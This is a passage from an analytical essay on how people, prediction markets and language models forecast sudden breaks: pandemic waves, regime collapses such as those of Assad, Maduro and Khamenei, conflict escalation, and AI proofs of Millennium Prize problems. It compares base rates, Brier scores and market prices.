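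The team trained and tuned it on data from January 2021 to September 2022 and tested it on the following 16 weeks in all 50 states. They compared it with models that used only numerical data and with PrevTrend, a rule that forecasts the same probabilities for every state, equal to the share of states in each of the five categories in the latest data. A GRU, a type of neural network, had the best average rank among the numerical models. The table gives the share of forecasts whose most likely category was correct and a Brier score over all five categories, which would be 0.80 for a forecast that gave every category equal probability.

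| Forecaster | Correct, 1 week | Brier, 1 week | Correct, 3 weeks | Brier, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 0.660 | 34.3% | 0.761 |
| GRU, numbers only | 46.8% | 0.667 | 37.8% | 0.745 |
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 0.668 | 45.4% | 0.739 |
| PandemicLLM, 13 billion | 56.0% | 0.634 | 46.4% | 0.695 |
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion | 57.1% | 0.667 | 48.6% | 0.687 |

PandemicLLM was clearly better at picking the right category, but its probabilities were less impressive. At one week, two of its three versions had slightly worse Brier scores than PrevTrend. When the 13-billion-parameter version gave a category a probability of at least 85%, that category was correct 73% of the time at one week and 64% at three weeks, so it was overconfident, as the Hub's teams had been.

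National admissions fell, levelled off and then rose from November 2022, so the test period included a turn. Du and colleagues found the largest gains over the other models when admissions were falling or nearing a peak. When the 13-billion-parameter version forecast a substantial increase, admissions rose at least moderately in 74% of cases one week ahead and 62% three weeks ahead. These figures show how often such forecasts were false alarms, but not how many of the real increases the model caught.

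The first authoritative report on the properties of BQ.1, the variant behind that winter's rise, appeared on 27 October 2022. The researchers added a summary of the report and the variant's share of infections to the descriptions for the same week, without retraining the model. With information on variants, the 13-billion-parameter version's weighted squared error on three-week forecasts was 28.2% lower on average than without it.

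Virologists detected and described BQ.1, and the model, which did not foresee the variant, used their description to forecast admissions better. This is useful because it addresses the weakness that made the Hub's case forecasts fail. The evidence is thin, however. The test's 800 state-weeks all come from one national wave with one change of variant, so they are far from independent. The researchers also designed the system after the wave, when they already knew that BQ.1 had mattered. Someone working live would have had to decide which of several new variants to include in the description. Experiments that give newer language models unlabelled COVID-19 and measles series separately test whether such models recognise a turning point.

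### Outbreaks in 2025 and 2026

Research on language models for disease forecasting has continued. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (2026) covers hospital admissions, and *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* covers diseases that doctors must report. The harder test is for an AI system to publish a forecast before an outbreak's course is known and for others to score it later. There are still few such forecasts, and most of the dated public forecasts for recent outbreaks come from people.

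In October 2025, 153 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median forecast of 50 deaths before 2026 from the Ebola outbreak that had begun in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September. The middle half of their distribution ran from 42 to 65, and the WHO had counted 45 deaths when the outbreak ended on 1 December. The forecast was good, but the outbreak was already fading in October, so the forecasters were right to expect little change. At the same time, 16 forecasters estimated when human cases of the H5N1 bird flu strain now circulating would exceed 500,000, which would be a break on the scale of early COVID-19. Their median date was June 2032, and the middle half of their distribution ran from July 2030 to beyond January 2040.

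## Can anyone forecast the fall of a regime?

In early March 2020, forecasters could have seen the pandemic coming by extending the count of cases outside China. Nobody keeps a similar count of the people who would abandon a government in a crisis. Opponents of a dictator hide their views, and officers who would desert keep quiet until they leave. Forecasters have to work from what they can observe, such as the type of government, its record of violence, protests and troop movements.

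### Kuran's account of surprise revolutions

The people with the most at stake in a revolution have often failed to see it coming. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that a CIA study in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, the Shah's opponent, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest, and in December Khomeini's aides were still seeking another place of exile for him, to move to once his permission to stay in France expired. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that revolution would come to Russia only after his own generation had died.

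Kuran, an economist, explains these failures by preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view. In his model, each person chooses whether to publicly support the government or the opposition. One person's choice hardly affects who wins, so people consider only how it affects them. They benefit from joining a side with many supporters, but they suffer from hiding what they think.

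Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of the public that the person expects to back the opposition openly. The payoffs are

Backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

where f and F are the rewards of belonging to each side and N is the value of being honest. As S grows, the payoff from opposition rises and the payoff from loyalty falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the value of S at which he or she changes sides.

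In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets, and the government adds a constant c for the fear it inspires. The threshold is then 1 − x + c/2. If c is 0.4, someone who strongly prefers the opposition in private (x = 0.9) joins it only when 30% of the public already has. If the police lose their nerve and c falls to 0.2, the threshold falls to 20%, although the person's opinion of the government has not changed.

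Three hypothetical countries have ten people each, and each person must see a certain number of open opponents before joining them. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls a country's list of these numbers, in ascending order, a threshold sequence.

| Country | Thresholds of its ten people | Average | Open opponents in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.7 | 1 |
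| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.6 | 9 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

In country A, one person protests alone because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters before joining. Country B is identical except that its second person needs to see only one. That person joins the first, the third person then sees two protesters and joins as well, and the process continues until nine of the country's ten people are protesting. Country C stays quiet even though nearly everyone there is much readier to revolt than the average person in B.

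All three countries look the same at the start, with one protester each. A survey of average discontent would rank C as the most dangerous and barely distinguish A from B. To predict when a revolution will start, a forecaster would need to know the whole sequence of thresholds, and even the people in it may not know their own thresholds until they have to choose whether to protest.

Kuran later applied this account to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of those governments so well that they misled each other about the chances of an uprising. When it became clear that Soviet troops would not intervene, thresholds fell across the region, and each successful uprising encouraged people in neighbouring countries. People who joined late then presented themselves as long-standing opponents, according to the summary of Kuran's argument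 in *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). Historians who later look for causes therefore find far more discontent than anyone could have measured beforehand.

The theory is hard to test because nobody observes thresholds, so a quiet country and a revolution both fit it. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, says the Arab uprisings looked like cascades because they were sudden, spread quickly between countries, and began without a strong organised opposition. A researcher who can choose the thresholds afterwards can always make a model fit events like those.

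Kuran also limits the theory to unanticipated mass revolutions, which excludes coups and long civil wars. Coups also depend on coordination, since an officer who moves alone is likely to fail. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses data from many countries to estimate separately how desirable a coup is, how strong the regime is and how good the plotters' information is. The separate estimates matter for forecasting because a change that makes coups more frequent doesn't necessarily make them more successful.

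### Statistical models of instability

Even if nobody can observe thresholds, a forecaster can still ask which kinds of country tend to collapse. The Political Instability Task Force, a research programme that the US government started in the 1990s, took this approach. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers the onset of civil wars and democratic reversals from 1955 to 2003. Its model uses regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and state discrimination against minorities. With a two-year lead, the model was over 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

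Even with that accuracy, most of a model's warnings can be false, because instability rarely begins. Suppose it begins in 2% of country-years, and a model is right 80% of the time both for countries that become unstable and for those that don't. In 1,000 country-years, or about six years for the whole world, there are 20 onsets, and the model flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 980, or 196. Only 16 of its 212 warnings are true, or about 7.5%.

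A forecaster who always predicted stability would be right 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the model, but the model is more useful because it identifies countries at higher risk. Only four of the 788 country-years without a warning (0.5%) had an onset of instability, so a flagged country is about 15 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one. An aid agency can use that ratio to decide where to post staff. The model is less useful to a foreign ministry that wants to know whether a particular government will fall, because 12 out of 13 warnings are wrong. For half of the warnings to be correct, the model's false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.6%.

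Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, interprets the task force's 80% in its slides as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen country heading for instability above a randomly chosen stable one. A good ranking doesn't change the arithmetic, because stable countries far outnumber those heading for instability.

The share of true warnings also depends on how broadly researchers define the event. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) counts 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4%. At that base rate, about a third of the warnings would be true from the same model that is right 80% of the time, both for country-years with an event and for those without. Comparing two systems therefore requires the base rate as well as the accuracy.

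These models are also subject to ordinary structural breaks, in which a country with the same measurements no longer carries the same risk. *The Future is a Moving Target* finds that the predictive power of Goldstone and colleagues' model varies a good deal over time and was highest in 1995–2004, the period they used to validate it. That choice of period therefore made the model look more accurate than it was at other times, and a user in 2010 or 2020 should have expected less from it.

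Models that forecast over shorter periods sometimes come close to the date of a change. In a forecast delivered on 8 May 2014, researchers working for the task force put Thailand among the countries most likely to have an irregular change of leader between April and September. The Thai army took power on 22 May. Bosnia and Egypt were also among the highest risks, but neither had such a change in those months.

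### First outbreaks and relapses

Forecasters of armed conflict have more data, because they can count deaths every month. VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths for countries and for small squares of the map, up to 36 months ahead. In the 2023/24 round of its prediction challenge, the organisers asked teams for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities attached. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a new pattern-matching method with VIEWS's live forecasts, identifies six months as the best horizon and expresses doubt that anyone can reliably forecast a conflict's course a year ahead.

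Most of the skill in these systems comes from the history of violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tests a model that uses past patterns of conflict but no political or economic data. Over 36 months its AUC was 0.93. Only the best VIEWS ensemble, with hundreds more variables, did slightly better, and the simple model was ahead in the first three months. Its average precision, roughly the share of warnings that are true as the user works down the list, was only 0.27, so most warnings were false even though the ranking was excellent.

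Death counts are also an imperfect guide to whether a government will fall. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests its method against VIEWS for August 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Syria was not among the six countries with the most deaths in that period. A system could have forecast Syrian deaths quite well without providing any useful information about whether Assad would fall.

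The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting first outbreaks of violence, as opposed to relapses, the hard problem of conflict prediction. Countries fall into a conflict trap in which one round of violence makes the next more likely, so recent violence is an extremely strong predictor. But it doesn't help predict violence in a country that has been at peace, where the risk is usually below 1%. If the risk were 0.5%, forecasts with the same 80% accuracy would give four true warnings and 199 false ones in 1,000 cases, so only 2% of the warnings would be true. Mueller and Rauh look for subtler signs in these countries by tracking the topics in newspaper reports. They point out that if forecasts are imprecise and interventions often fail, it makes sense for a government to act only in the few cases with the highest risk.

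In *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, an article from The Economist in May 2026, Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit says that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS, and only once strife is under way. The article's example of a successful forecast also concerns an existing crisis, the decades-old one in Somalia. In April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration forecast that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people there over three months, and weeks later one of its data scientists thought the figure might be only a few per cent off.

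### Assad, December 2024

Syria's civil war began in 2011, and by 2019 Assad looked secure. That year more than 2,500 people answered Good Judgment Open's *Will Bashar al-Assad cease to be president of Syria* (2019), and the crowd's final forecast was a 3% chance that he would. He stayed in power through that year and the next four.

An armed offensive began west of Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and Assad fled 11 days later. The collapse surprised everyone, according to *How the world got Syria wrong* (Lister, 2024). The best record of how opinion moved is a contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market, on whether Assad would stay in office until the end of the year. *Betting on Assad's Fall* (Wolinsky, 2024) describes its price from day to day. The table combines those prices with the forecast from the Metaculus question *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?*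 (2024) and the chronology of the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

| Date in 2024 | Military situation | Chance that Assad would be gone by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Before Aleppo fell | Offensive not yet successful | 3.5% (Polymarket) |
| 29 November | Rebels hold most of Aleppo | 4.8% (Polymarket) |
| 30 November | Rebels make large gains | 34% (Polymarket) |
| 5–6 December | Hama has fallen | 30% (Metaculus) |
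| 7 December | Homs falls | 70% to over 90% (Polymarket) |

The price of 34% on 30 November, a week or so before the end, was respectable, because a trader could see from it that something unusual was happening. The price of 3.5% before the offensive is harder to judge. It probably meant very little, since traders gain almost nothing by correcting a price that is already near zero. But if it was the chance over the roughly five weeks left in the year, it corresponds to about 30% over a full year, which would be a high risk for any ruler.

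The market's clearest mistake came on 29 November. Most of Syria's second city had fallen in two days, but the price had risen by little more than a cent. Wolinsky posted that day that the contract looked too cheap, and thought it should trade at 20 to 30 cents. He made money on it, and a trader who had lost money on the same bet during one of Assad's earlier defeats would have had less reason to publish an account. But Wolinsky stated his view before the price jumped, and he based it on public information.

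Experts reasoned from the earlier defeats. WiredGov's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024) includes a comment, written after the fall of Aleppo, that describes how Assad's forces had collapsed in eastern Aleppo in 2012, Raqqa in 2013 and Idlib in 2015. He had survived each time. The comment says he might be toppled but that another ceasefire is the most likely outcome. WiredGov posted it on 9 December, the day after Assad fled.

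Metaculus volunteers made a similar judgement on 5 and 6 December, giving Assad a 70% chance of lasting the month, based on only 29 forecasts. The question was also open to AI systems, but the page shows a single combined forecast. The crowd on Good Judgment Open's *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (2024), which opened on 2 December, finished at 80% for a departure before April.

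Engelsberg Ideas' *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise* argues that intelligence failures usually come from misinterpreting information, less often from lacking it. That fits the days after Aleppo fell, when the news was public and forecasters disagreed about its meaning, better than it fits the month before. The heavy losses of Assad's allies in Lebanon and Iran were public knowledge, but whether his soldiers would fight was close to one of Kuran's hidden thresholds, because a conscript's willingness to hold a position depends on whether he expects the next unit to hold.

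### Maduro, January 2026

US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would be out by the end of that month. Its price reached 24.5% on 17 December, the day after President Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers, according to Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster*. It then fell as low as 5.5%, according to Fortune (2026). On Kalshi, a competing market, traders put the chance that he would leave before February at about 13%, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026).

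Traders had therefore identified the possibility and priced it fairly in mid-December, then marked it down as the raid approached. This was understandable, because they could see the blockade but not the plans for a raid, and each week without an attack made one in January look less likely.

At least one account did much better. It opened less than a week before the raid, bet only on Maduro's exit and war with Venezuela, and won over $400,000. GBH (2026) reports that its owner staked $32,000 hours before Trump ordered the operation. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, with using classified information to place the bets. They allege he helped plan the operation from 8 December, as Fortune reported at the time. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke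 goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

If the allegation is true, someone who knew exactly what was planned was trading, and the public price hardly reflected it. Four Pillars traced the account's purchases and found that it paid an average of about 7 cents for its early contracts and that its largest purchases did not move the price significantly. Insider trading can in principle make a market more accurate, but here it gave other people no warning.

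The market's odds swung widely even while the raid was under way. Newser's timeline puts the chance at about 50% at 1:45 a.m. and two-thirds soon after 2 a.m. It had dropped to about 36% by 4:10 a.m., and ten minutes later it was 95.5%. Traders evidently knew something was happening in Venezuela but could not tell whether Maduro was still in office.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran is the best-documented of the three cases, because forecasters were already asking about its government in 2025. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, disagreed widely about whether the government would fall. One of them, Nuño Sempere, started from a base rate. He counted Afghanistan, Syria, Iraq and, more doubtfully, Lebanon as regime changes in the region over 25 years, and estimated a rate of 2% to 4% a year. The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, since four changes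 in 25 years make 4% a year if the region has four countries and 2% if it has eight. Sempere raised the figure for recent events, considered a tenfold rise excessive, and put the chance of a fall by the end of August at 7%. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, also recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting. It compares this to a doctor who considers how often similar patients have a disease before looking at the patient's pallor.

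Protests broke out across Iran in late December 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked the country, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the strikes. The forecasts in the table are all market prices except Good Judgment Open's. They come from Miller's *Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), Mammoth Times' *Betting on a Revolution?* (2026), Good Judgment Open's *Before 6 June 2026, will Ali Khamenei either flee Iran* (2026), IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) and *Iran Regime Collapse Odds at 22% on $11.6M Volume* (2026).

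| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Khamenei out by the end of 2026 | 30% | Yes |
| 13 January | Khamenei out by the end of 2026 | 65% | Yes |
| 13 January | Khamenei out by 31 January | 24% | No |
| 24 January | Khamenei out by 28 February | 21% | Died on about that date, payout disputed |
| About 21 February | Khamenei out by 6 June | 45% | Yes |
| 23 February | US strike by 27 February | 13% | No, strikes began on 28 February |
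| 1 March | Regime falls by 31 March | 22% | No |

These forecasters gave the event a high probability months ahead, but they didn't predict when it would happen. The 45% forecast covered the 15 weeks to 6 June. Spread evenly, it gives about 4% for each week, including the week Khamenei died. On 23 February Polymarket traders put the chance of a US strike at 13% or less for every date up to 27 February, the day before the attack.

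Some of the high prices were also based on the wrong cause. The jump from 30% to 65% followed the protests, but a foreign attack ended Khamenei's rule. Part of any price on his exit reflected his age rather than politics, since he was 86 and about one man in ten of that age dies within a year. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders had staked more than $115 million on the February contract and were still arguing on 3 March over whether he had died in time.

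Khamenei's death did not end the regime, and by 9 March his son Mojtaba had succeeded him. On 1 March the market had put the chance of the regime falling before 2027 at 54%. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, report that American intelligence agencies had judged regime change unlikely in either a short or a long war. In May, The Economist reported that an AI system at RAND, an American research institute, gave regime collapse a 20% chance by the end of 2026. That is less than half the market's estimate in March, but by May the government had survived the loss of its leader and the worst of the shock, so new information may explain much of the difference.

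Two analysts' statements from January show why dates matter. Janes' *Anti-government protests alone unlikely to lead to government overthrow in Iran* (2026), dated 9 January, judged an overthrow unlikely within four weeks, and none occurred. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Days of the Iranian Regime Are Numbered* (2026), published three weeks later, gave no date or probability, so no outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

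### Language models on conflict

RAND's 20% figure covers only one country. Researchers have begun to test language models on many cases, though mostly on whether existing violence will get worse. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days, giving them only the country's name and the dates. Violence escalated in 132 (20%) of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries.

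Nemkova compared the models with simpler methods. A "persistence" rule forecast escalation if deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used eleven measures of recent violence but not the country's identity. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of escalations a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The counts below are calculated from Nemkova's published rates and may be off by a few.

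| Method | Escalations caught, of 132 | False alarms, in 528 other cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no escalation" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "escalation" | 132 | 528 | 0.33 |
| Persistence | 43 | 106 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 110 | 346 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 0.33 |

One case in five in the test was an escalation, so always forecasting no change was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the regression, 59% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama. As with recessions, never predicting a break is the most accurate approach but useless as a warning. The regression had the best F1 score, but only 30% of its warnings were correct.

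The models' errors are more informative than their scores. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that English-language media rarely cover, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred there, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types rather than forecasting. A forecaster who does this has a base rate for each country but cannot tell when escalation will come, which is the most serious weakness in anticipating a sudden break.

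Giving the models the recent trend in conflict events made them worse overall, with F1 falling to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did improve on the four heavily covered countries, where it had previously caught nothing. Both models date from 2024, neither could search for news, and each answered only once, so we can't infer from this result how a current system with search tools would do. But it does show that a model can be given the relevant numbers and still use them less well than a small regression does.

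Other studies give the models more information. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on the Horn of Africa and the Middle East, with and without recent news summaries. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) supplies 60 days of conflict statistics and the scores of two machine-learning models, and asks for forecasts of the next 14 days in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Escalation followed in 21% of its 310 main cases. All five countries were already at war or had a long-running insurgency, so it also tests relapse and escalation.

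A test of Mueller and Rauh's hard problem would need countries at peace and far more cases than Nemkova's test. If each case carried a 1% risk, a test the size of Nemkova's would contain about seven outbreaks, too few to distinguish a model that caught four of them from one that caught two.

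## Why did forecasters miss AI's breakthroughs in mathematics?

AI companies advertise their models' test scores, so people who forecast AI progress have years of public measurements to work from. Forecasters of revolutions have no comparable record, because officers who plan to desert hide it. Most forecasters of AI progress still missed the biggest mathematical results of 2026 by wide margins, and many had been underestimating AI since at least 2022.

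The clearest cases involve the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. At the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a second in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

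### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

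By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
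| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results, like the recessions of 2008–09, had a common cause, which was that language models improved faster than expected. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'.

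The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened.

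Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general scepticism about technology can't explain their AI forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, as forecasters would if they assumed that every technology advances at a typical rate.

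### Dates for a famous open problem

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That year comes from curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds of the survey, respondents gave pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a distribution to each person's answers and combined the distributions. Both steps require judgement, so the exact year deserves little weight, but the typical researcher clearly expected to wait decades.

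Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked volunteers when an AI working alone would solve a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Between July 2025 and June 2026, AI became much better at mathematics, but the median forecast moved only seven months earlier, from July 2036 to December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030.

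The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The three groups gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely with each other. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

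Panelists with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within a year or a year and a half. Panelists with low estimates argued that known techniques can solve Olympiad questions but Millennium problems need new concepts. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Press reports later identified Hassabis's problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company produced the proof 20 months after his statement, two months later than his longer estimate.

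The question's wording also lowered the short-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains that he counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He will almost certainly be right about 2027, because the institute cannot recognise a proof from September 2026 before late 2028. Anyone who read his 2% as the chance of an AI proof by the end of 2027 would have been badly misled.

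Forecasts made closer to the event were no better. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). By then, the best AI forecasters matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. After the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year at 10%, Williams reports.

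| Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Famous open problem solved by AI around 2054 | September 2026 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof in September 2026, prize not possible before late 2028 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | Millennium problem solved by AI alone, and published, in December 2035 | Proof in September 2026 |
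| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% for a Millennium problem in 2026 | September 2026 |
| After the September proof | LEAP superforecasters | 10% for another by the end of 2026 | November 2026 |
| Just before 20 November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis proved around 2035 | November 2026 |

### Two proofs in eleven weeks

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 running at once, and the agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

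A few people outside OpenAI knew more. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools from both companies, and had a breakthrough on 15 August (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). So in late August, the probability a forecaster should have given to a solution in 2026 depended heavily on whom they knew, as it did for Maduro's capture in the last days of 2025.

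By contrast, there was plenty of public warning before the Riemann proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his own route to the proof began with a result in that release, and he finished on 16 November. His announcement was still a huge surprise, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

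Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, just before the proof, the Metaculus forecast for it was about 2035 and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Claude's forecast was lower than any of these. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Yet the slow Metaculus forecast, an even chance by 2035, implied about 0.8% over 40 days, assuming a constant hazard of 7.4% a year for the roughly nine years remaining.

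The 0.05% figure is close to an estimate based only on the problem's age. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, a problem that has stayed open for 167 years has one chance in 169 of being solved in the next year, or about 0.065% over 40 days. A forecaster who knew nothing about 2026 could have given almost the same answer as Claude.

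The biggest error Claude later listed was that it hadn't treated the question itself as evidence that the event might already have happened. Suppose the chance of a proof is 0.05% before anyone asks, and people are 100 times as likely to ask about the next 40 days if a proof exists or is close. Once someone asks, the chance rises to almost 5%, or to 33% if people are 1,000 times as likely to ask. The size of this correction depends on who is asking. A question from an automated list isn't evidence of a proof, and false rumours also make people ask. OpenAI's researchers made the same inference in September, when they treated a rumour as a reason to try the problems themselves.

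Traders then raised the market price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another of the seven problems, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The odds rose more than 19-fold, from 1:19 to better than 1:1. To justify that, news of the Riemann proof would have to be more than 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it is not. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks the old price was too low.

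The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution before the end of 2026, which was then 37 days away. If the daily chance of a resolution stayed constant through 2027, the chance of one before 2028 would be about 85%, well above the market price. The two prices are consistent only if traders thought a resolution was unusually likely in the next few weeks, perhaps because they suspected that a proof already existed. Mowshowitz considers 16% too high and the prices for 2029 and later too low.

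### Why the estimates were too low

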